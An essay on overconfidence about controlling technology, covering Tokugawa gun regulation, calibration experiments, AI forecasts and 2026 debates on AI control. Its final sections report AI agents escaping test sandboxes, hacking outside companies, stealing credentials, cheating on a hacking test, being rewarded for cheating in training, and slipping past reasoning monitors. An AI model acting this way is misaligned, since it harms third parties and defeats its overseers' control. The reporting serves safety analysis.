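In Perrin's account, Portuguese travellers brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths quickly copied and improved them. By 1575 guns were deciding battles. After a rebellion in 1637, the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, partly because the warrior class revered the sword and saw guns as a threat to its position. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin thought the example should encourage people trying to control nuclear weapons (passage reproduced by the Nippon Foundation).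 The historian Watt (1979), in *A giant step back*, enjoyed the story but doubted its wider lessons, including Perrin's claim that it proved a society could prosper without economic growth.

Japanese historians have since rejected the central claim. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) summarises their findings from the records of villages and domains (the territories of regional lords). In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by peasants rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, after the rebellion. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the lord's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

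Perrin's account had some basis in law. In 1588, before the Tokugawa came to power, the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears, bows and guns, but his officials mostly collected blades. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) cites a list from one province with 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. Enomoto argues that the aim was to distinguish warriors from everyone else. After the 1637 rebellion, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639.

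The Tokugawa government controlled guns closely instead of abolishing them. Peasants with a licence could use them to hunt or to scare boar and deer away from crops. Villages kept track of the guns and could refuse one to a person they distrusted, as one village did to a man for being selfish. In 1610 the government threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and peasants also came to an informal understanding not to shoot at each other, and during protests peasants fired guns only as signals.

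The government also restricted supply. It required gunsmiths at Nagahama, a main centre of production, to get approval for what they made, and paid them a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that they would not sell to unauthorised buyers. Galindo García reports that smiths in Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 and about 500 or fewer a year by around 1700. Farmers who could not get a licensed gun evaded the controls by buying hidden ones. There may have been 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period, or roughly one for every 150 to 200 people in a country of about 30 million.

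Perrin was right about part of this. Japanese armies had almost nobody to fight for two centuries, so they stopped fighting with guns, and Japanese gun design did not advance. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which fired without a burning cord, but they hardly used them. The shoguns held back the improvement and military use of guns in a country they had pacified and largely closed to foreign trade.

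The restraint ended when those conditions ended. From the 1840s, villagers increasingly used guns against armed gangs. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government let the lords rearm, and some of them later helped overthrow it. Japan is therefore a better example of how far a government can regulate a weapon its people still use than of how to control nuclear weapons, whose owners face armed rivals.

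Enomoto notes that both sides of the American gun debate have repeated Perrin's story, supporters of gun control as a success and opponents as the work of a dictatorship. Both trace Japan's present gun laws to it, but Enomoto traces them to the American-led occupation after 1945. The story lasted because it suited the people who repeated it, much like the Surgeon General's supposed remark about infectious disease.

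The Tokugawa case should stay on Maas's list, but as an example of strict regulation and slowed development rather than a ban. It was one of the best-known entries, and its description still turned out to be wrong when examined closely. The more obscure entries have had less scrutiny, so some of their descriptions are probably wrong too.

### How the records mislead in both directions

Histories tend to understate restraint because it leaves fewer records than disaster does. A reactor meltdown can leave behind an official inquiry, lawsuits and an abandoned town, while a decision not to build a reactor may leave only a memo in a closed archive. Some technologies may be so completely forgotten that a historian would not think to ask why they are missing.

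A list of technologies that people delayed or gave up has the opposite bias, because its compiler goes looking for such cases. Suppose a researcher finds 160 genuine cases, about the number on Maas's longer working list. That would be 80% of the technologies seriously proposed in the same period if there were 200 of them, but 0.8% if there were 20,000. Finding more cases does not help unless someone also counts the proposals that went ahead. Suleyman's list of 24 has the reverse fault, because it leaves out the proposals that came to nothing.

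### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as an old military research budget, a set of patent applications or a published forecast. In 1967, for example, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A researcher could find out what became of every item on such a list and work out the reasons from documents written at the time. Two people should classify each case separately, because motives are easy to misread.

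The researcher would also have to fix a period, such as thirty years, to avoid mixing long delays with permanent refusals, and should record restraint by one country separately from restraint by everyone. The hardest step would be to exclude technologies that could never have worked. If another country later built the technology, that would help show it was feasible, but if nobody did, engineers would have to judge whether anyone could have.

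McNamara's secret 1963 study listed eight countries that might build the bomb, and four of them did. With only eight cases, the true rate of restraint among countries like these could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Because McNamara picked the likeliest candidates, the rate would be higher among all countries able to build a bomb.

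## Experiments on overconfidence

Historians have only a few dozen usable claims about controlling technology, but psychologists can ask a group of people hundreds of questions with known answers, and how sure they are of each answer. Since the 1950s, psychologists have mostly found that people are too sure, especially on hard questions. They have also found people whose confidence matches their accuracy, and conditions under which overconfidence shrinks or disappears.

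### Ranges that are too narrow

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students to estimate quantities they were unlikely to know, such as how many foreign cars the United States had imported in a year. For each quantity, students gave a low figure that they thought had a 1% chance of being too high and a high figure that they thought had a 1% chance of being too low. The true number should have fallen outside 2% of these ranges. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, it fell outside 46% of them, even though all the students knew the basics of decision analysis.

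Changing the wording helped little. When Alpert and Raiffa asked for ranges that would miss the true value only 0.2% of the time, 40% missed. When they asked for the minimum and maximum possible values, which should always contain the true value, 47% missed. They then showed three new groups how badly they had done on ten questions, urged them to widen their ranges and gave them ten more. Two of the groups cut their misses from 39% to 23%, and the third from 21% to 9%.

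Other researchers repeated the experiment many times. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected, people who gave 98% ranges missed between 5% and 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. Some of the variation came from the topic. Students missed only 7 to 10% of the time when they estimated facts about their own group, such as how many preferred Scotch to bourbon. The form of the question also mattered. When one team asked people to name ranges, 34% of the ranges missed. When the team gave other people a figure and asked how likely the truth was to exceed it, such as whether Canada had more than 25 million people, only 5% of the true values fell outside the ranges their answers implied.

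In 1973 a researcher named Brown gave 31 people the past figures for 14 quantities, including the consumer price index, and asked them for a range that they were 98% sure would contain the next figure. The ranges missed 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would have contained the correct answer, but the participants relied on their own ideas instead.

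The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people set a range by starting from a best guess and moving too little from it in either direction. Engineers who estimate failure rates could make the same mistake. In 1976 Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that Rasmussen's reactor study used such ranges at every level of its calculation, so the errors would compound. The Lewis panel criticised the study's error bounds two years later.

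### Physicists' error bars

Physicists, unlike students guessing at car imports, stake their reputations on their measurements, and they publish an uncertainty with each one. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared old measurements and recommended values with later, more precise ones. If the uncertainties had been right, about 2% of the later figures would have been more than 2.3 standard deviations from the older ones. The actual share was considerably higher, and Henrion and Fischhoff concluded that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors.

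In 1929 the American physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled the best available values of physical constants, put the speed of light at 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941, with more measurements to draw on, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so the 1929 figure was within its stated margin and the 1941 figure was off by four times its margin. More data made his estimate worse, as it did for the CIA's analysts.

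Physicists can calculate the random scatter in their readings, but they have to judge how large a hidden flaw in the apparatus might be, because repeating the measurement with the same apparatus will not reveal it. Particle physicists have adapted by setting a much stricter standard of proof than usual. They normally announce a discovery only when chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. A field that keeps finding its own errors can build in a margin for them, though it has to set that margin from experience rather than calculate it in advance.

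### The illusion of control

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment with office workers who bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. Before the draw, the seller asked each of them how much they would sell their ticket for. Those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called this the illusion of control. She argued that features of a skilled task, such as choice, practice or competition, lead people to act as if they could influence pure chance.

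The price people asked for their tickets is only indirect evidence of what they believed about their odds, because they might have asked more out of attachment to the ticket or fear of regretting the sale. Economists who used real stakes to test whether control raises people's confidence found much less of an effect. In a 2010 experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, people preferred to roll the die themselves, but they did not bet more when they rolled it, and the preference vanished when rolling it themselves cost money. In 2016 Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto let people control either the draw or the choice of lottery, and found no effect on their bets or on how likely they thought they were to win.

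Lottery tickets are also a poor model for a reactor or a laboratory, whose operators do have some control. In a 2011 study, Francesca Gino and two colleagues varied how much control people had. People with little control overestimated it, as Langer would have expected, but people with a great deal underestimated it. An operator with real but imperfect control could therefore overestimate or underestimate it. This makes the illusion of control weaker evidence about technology than the studies of ranges.

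### How hindsight changes the past

Also in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. People who did not know how it ended gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Fischhoff told others that the British had won and asked them to judge the chances as if they did not know, and they gave about 57%. People who were told of a different outcome also gave that outcome a higher probability. Fischhoff called this tendency "creeping determinism", and it is now usually known as hindsight bias.

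People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the students to recall their estimates. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events that happened, and lower ones to events that did not. People who misremember in this way notice few surprises that they could learn from.

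Hindsight bias has held up better in later studies than the illusion of control. A 2004 review of 95 studies found a moderate average effect. In 2021, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the 1975 experiment and got similar results.

Hindsight bias can affect how we judge every historical case of misplaced confidence. A reader who knows that the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949 will find the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld more telling than they were in 1947, when analysts had to weigh them against surveys and rumours. After decades of safe gene splicing, the worry at Asilomar also looks sillier than it was, which may be part of why James Watson came to call the danger imaginary. Feynman spoke to the shuttle's engineers after Challenger had broken up, so hindsight may have raised their estimate of about 1 in 100. But the later record roughly matches that estimate, since the fleet flew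 110 more times and lost one more shuttle.

Dated documents partly protect against hindsight bias. The CIA's written forecasts gave the wrong date, and hindsight cannot change that, but it does affect the judgment that the analysts should have known better. Testing that judgment fairly would mean showing the evidence of 1947 to people who did not know the result, and hardly any historian can find such people.

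### When people are well calibrated

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that researchers had produced much of the overconfidence they found by picking tricky questions. In 1991 he and two colleagues asked students which of two randomly chosen German cities was larger. The students were right about 72% of the time and, on average, 71% confident. On general-knowledge questions chosen in the usual way, they were right 53% of the time and 67% confident. When he asked students how many of the last 50 questions they had answered correctly, most did not overestimate.

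The objection that psychologists picked hard questions fits older results. In a 1962 study that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, students and clinical psychologists judged from personality tests whether men were in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. The judges were overconfident overall, but on the easy cases they were right 87% of the time and only 83% confident. The objection works much less well when people estimate a quantity by giving a range. In 2004 Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people's ranges were still too narrow on randomly chosen questions, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People also seldom ask for assurances about easy matters. For example, whether a new weapon will stay secret is a hard question, like those the psychologists picked.

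Weather forecasters show that practice can make confidence more accurate. The US Weather Bureau checked its forecasts of rain and snow from April 1967 to March 1968, and Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce a quarter of the results. In more than 16,800 forecasts for the period just ahead, the stated probability differed from the actual frequency by 3 percentage points on average. Forecasters also did well when they gave ranges for the next day's temperature. In two experiments, ranges that should have missed the actual temperature 25% of the time missed it 27% and 21% of the time.

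Forecasters had not always been so good. In 1951, eight in Salt Lake City predicted rain too often. Lichtenstein and colleagues think the forecasters may have been hedging, since people complain more when rain catches them without an umbrella than when they carry one for nothing. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the later improvement partly to years of experience using probabilities.

Feedback alone is not enough, however. One expert predicted attendance at 175 films and double bills over more than a year and learned the result each time. The expert's ranges stayed too narrow and improved only in the first few days. Training can help, but *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that the benefit carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. Being well calibrated about rain therefore does not guarantee good calibration on other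 subjects, and a reactor engineer who has never seen a core melt has had no feedback on the most important estimate, the probability of a meltdown.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI are a newer test than general-knowledge questions, and more is at stake. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), to forecast threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers had become known.

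Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. They forecast results on three standard tests of language models and whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave the four outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The same improvements in language models contributed to all four outcomes, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. Had the outcomes been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'.

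Experts and superforecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress, so they did not simply lean towards predicting slow change. Experts expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In *Wave 2* (2025), which covers August and September of that year, experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2027. They gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI agents solved one of the problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September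 2026.

Many of those who gave low figures reasoned from a base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others said that the task needed creativity or a new kind of AI. People who gave high figures often cited a remark by DeepMind's chief executive that his team was close to a solution. That claim proved the better guide, although a rival, OpenAI, reached the solution. The base rate came from people working without such tools, which was the wrong reference class.

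In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, scored a wider set of forecasts from the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. He also scored his own forecasts, including a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

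The table compares some of these forecasts with the results. The row on task length comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecast, and when people made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% (2022) | Reached July 2025 |
| First Millennium-type problem solved by AI | About 2054, median of AI researchers (December 2024) | September 2026 |
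| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by end of 2026 | 32%, Todd, who was more optimistic than most (August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours, experts (April to May 2026) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
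| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $3.50 a kilogram, experts (2022) | $7.50 |

The task length in the table is the time a human expert would need. AI's task length was 1.5 hours when that survey opened, and it came close to the December forecast before the survey closed.

AI researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports four surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Researchers gave the year by which there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. Nobody can check these forecasts yet, but a well-calibrated group should not keep revising in the same direction. Forecasts of the Soviet bomb moved later instead, because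 people kept saying "five years" as the years went by.

Wording changes the answers a great deal. In the last of those surveys, the researchers gave 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation, 56 years later than the date they gave for every task. LEAP had a similar problem in 2025, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP's team had asked panellists what share of the panel would later pick each of several scenarios, but first reported the answers as the probability of the scenarios. They corrected this after readers objected.

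Some well-known forecasts expected too much of AI too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five it lists as due as wrong, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Still, the misses fit a pattern in Todd's scoring, where forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests but most correctly predicted that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. People who expected quick upheaval in workplaces assumed that employers would use an ability as soon as it existed, much as Kennedy assumed that countries able to build a bomb would build one.

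Accuracy on these questions does not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' scores on short-run questions and their estimates of the risk that AI or anything else would cause a catastrophe by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

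### From the laboratory to governments and companies

Experiments on overconfidence ask people what they believe, and those who answer badly usually face few consequences. Officials and executives also speak to win funding, calm the public or deter a rival. NASA's managers may have believed their figure of 1 in 100,000 for the risk of losing a shuttle, or they may have needed it, and these experiments can't show which. Lichtenstein and colleagues quote a related warning from the statistician Leonard Savage that experts who suspect listeners discount confident claims may start to exaggerate, which leads listeners to discount their claims further.

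Organisations also have an advantage over a student answering a questionnaire alone, because they can combine judgments. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. The gain depends on people making their estimates separately, so it shrinks when staff learn the director's number first or when analysts copy last year's report, as the CIA's analysts largely did.

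The nearest thing to an experiment on officials is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Most of them advised or commented on policy for a living, so inexperience cannot explain their poor results. But they were predicting events they did not control, such as elections and wars, whereas a company that promises to keep a system secure can spend money to keep that promise.

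The experiments support starting from the assumption that when someone in a government or company gives a range or a deadline without having had regular feedback, it is probably too tight. Ranges meant to miss 2% of the time missed anywhere from 5% to 50% of the time, depending on the topic and the question, so no fixed correction can turn an executive's "99% sure" into a true figure. The experiments also suggest better ways of asking, since people did much better when asked how likely a specified event was than when asked to name the limits of what was possible.

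In Issues in Science and Technology, Fischhoff asks whether intelligence analysts are like Tetlock's experts, whose confidence listeners should discount, or like weather forecasters, who know how much they know. He says nobody can tell unless the analysts state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with what happened.

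## Confidence about controlling AI in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI improves, but whether people can control it is a separate question. In 2025 and 2026, scholars, company leaders and the American president said that people could control AI, while more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies publicly expressed doubts. In 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

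### The case for confidence

The best-known scholarly case for confidence was *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are. They think it may transform society, but they object to treating it as something like a separate species.

Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, separates the invention of a method from the products that companies build with it and from the public's adoption of those products. If each stage takes years, organisations have time to notice and correct problems. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They would rely on familiar methods, such as monitoring a system,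 building in circuit breakers that halt it, and giving it access only to what it needs. They also think firms have commercial reasons to use these methods. Their example is Cruise, a self-driving car company that collapsed after a serious accident while its more careful rival Waymo grew.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent as people usually describe it, from their account of how people and machines will divide work. Their confidence about control therefore depends partly on a forecast of how capable AI will become. Slow adoption also does not protect anyone from a model that its developer is still testing, and the failures of 2026 happened during such testing.

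Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can make the risks of AI "very small" if they make the right choices. He argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed, as they would be in a roll of the dice. The risk of losing control, in his view, depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Yet in September 2025 he told an Axios event that there was a 25% chance of AI turning out very badly. The two statements are compatible if he thinks people may well make the wrong choices, and the 25% is the better guide to what he expected to happen.

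President Trump's confidence has more to do with competition. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He denied minimising the risks and said AI would do far more good than bad. The next day he posted that the "only control or 'guardrails'" AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He added in the same post that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium because he thought it would let China overtake the United States, but he wanted companies to take the lead in making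 AI safer.

Judging the claim that certain things "won't happen" requires knowing which things Trump meant and by when. AI agents had already broken into outside companies that summer, but some of the worst outcomes critics feared, such as a takeover of the internet, had not occurred. The claim about a strong president is even harder to test, and it could hold only for companies within the American government's reach.

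### The case for doubt

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter. They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of AI progress accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately set the pace of AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among those who signed.

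The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what they were supporting. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes their personal comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but much weaker evidence that they expect to lose control.

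In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or by March to September 2027, a similar group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet. An uneventful year would not prove him wrong, because he wrote about what such agents could do.

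He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying them to learn how to control stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Other people warned of extinction. Reuters' *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported that two Anthropic researchers, one of whom had resigned, said AI could wipe out humanity in the not-too-distant future. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio that year that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years.

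AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Asking people to picture a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more probable.

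Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The survey shows that many AI researchers did not consider the risk negligible, but nobody can tell from the results whether the true risk is 2% or 20%.

### How long a lead lasts

Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", which assumes that a country can win and stay ahead. One test of this is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models whose weights companies keep private. The research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at about a year in late 2024 and about three months in late 2025. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. The researcher Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight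 models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

The gap may be longer for particular abilities. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, published by Bloomberg, reported that Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, expected a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. British government testers tried an early version of Mythos in April 2026, so his estimate implies a lag of 8 to 12 months. Both estimated gaps are much shorter than the four-year American atomic monopoly.

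The United States tries to lengthen its lead by controlling exports of advanced chips. Chinese companies got round the controls partly by using data centres in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for chips that serve them this way. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access completely. Because a company's newest model is on average half an interval old, doubling the interval from six months to twelve would make Moonshot's newest model about three months older on average. A shortage of computing power would probably also make each release weaker. If the sources are right, the controls would give the United States useful extra time but not a monopoly.

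Open-weight models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the damage because it could not rely on an American one.

### Models that left their test environments

OpenAI had reasons to think that its test environment was secure. On 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. Its staff had tested and validated the environment. The AI agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service that supplied the packages. They were taking a test of hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to cheat, having inferred that it might hold the answers.

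OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes missed warnings. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who responded to a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests, and by 8 July agents had got out again. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised connection on 26 May. Hugging Face had already detected the intruders and announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

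OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but the company was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

METR, an independent institute that evaluates AI, found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously believed that only one or two agents had done so. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. They took a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data and stole credentials, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. Some agents declined to take part and wrote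 in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, and by the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were taking part in exercises against invented companies. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing firm that had built the exercises, knew that a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

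The models took login details and several hundred rows of data from one company. In another exercise, a model published malicious software that 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before an automatic security check removed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's infrastructure. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A second search in August found a fourth case, from January, that the first had missed.

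Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Gold's CNN report, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, which ran the test, had given the model internet access by mistake. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Irregular ran that test too, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026).

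Anthropic, Meta and Google all used the same testing firm, so their cases are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. The three meltdowns at Fukushima were similarly linked, because a single tsunami caused them all. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence about what models can do, because its agents had to break through a barrier that was in place.

It is harder to say how often models attack real targets. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, about 1 in 23,500. But we can't take this as the risk from a model with an open connection unless we know how many of those runs had one. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, told Bloomberg that Anthropic had found the attacks only because it started looking, and that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was.

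The failures that let the Claude models out were fairly ordinary. Anthropic admitted that checking every connection before the tests, or watching the records in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Ciaran Martin, who once led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in the field would call this sloppy, and that an ordinary security firm could face lawsuits for a similar mistake. The episode partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since well-known precautions would have prevented several of the break-ins. But it also undercuts their expectation that firms will take such precautions out of self-interest.

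### What the companies' own tests missed

Developers also test a model's behaviour before release, so that it should act acceptably even if a barrier fails. On 30 July Anthropic judged that its models' break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. It said the models had mistaken real companies for part of the simulation. The newest of the three had stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which was one of the company's reasons for "cautious optimism".

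Six weeks later Anthropic revised this judgment. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the records, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. The newest model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, changed its behavior little as the signs that the internet was real grew clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

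Anthropic's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Like the list of accidents in Rasmussen's reactor study, the audits covered only dangers that somebody had thought of. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. But before the harmful action, the newer models always stated that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the result is an uncertain guide to what they would do on the real internet.

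Software that monitors models had a similar weakness. Anthropic found that one type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

OpenAI researchers who reviewed the training records found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had rewarded this cheating. The hacking test had also given agents a reason to go too far. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly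 believed that the test would also check how they had found it.

The evidence is more reassuring about the products the public uses. OpenAI reports that models attack infrastructure up to 100 times less often, or better, when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. Anthropic says the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The companies had left these protections off during their most dangerous tests to measure the models' full abilities.

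### Promises to slow down and accept inspection

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones carried on. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited the change when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

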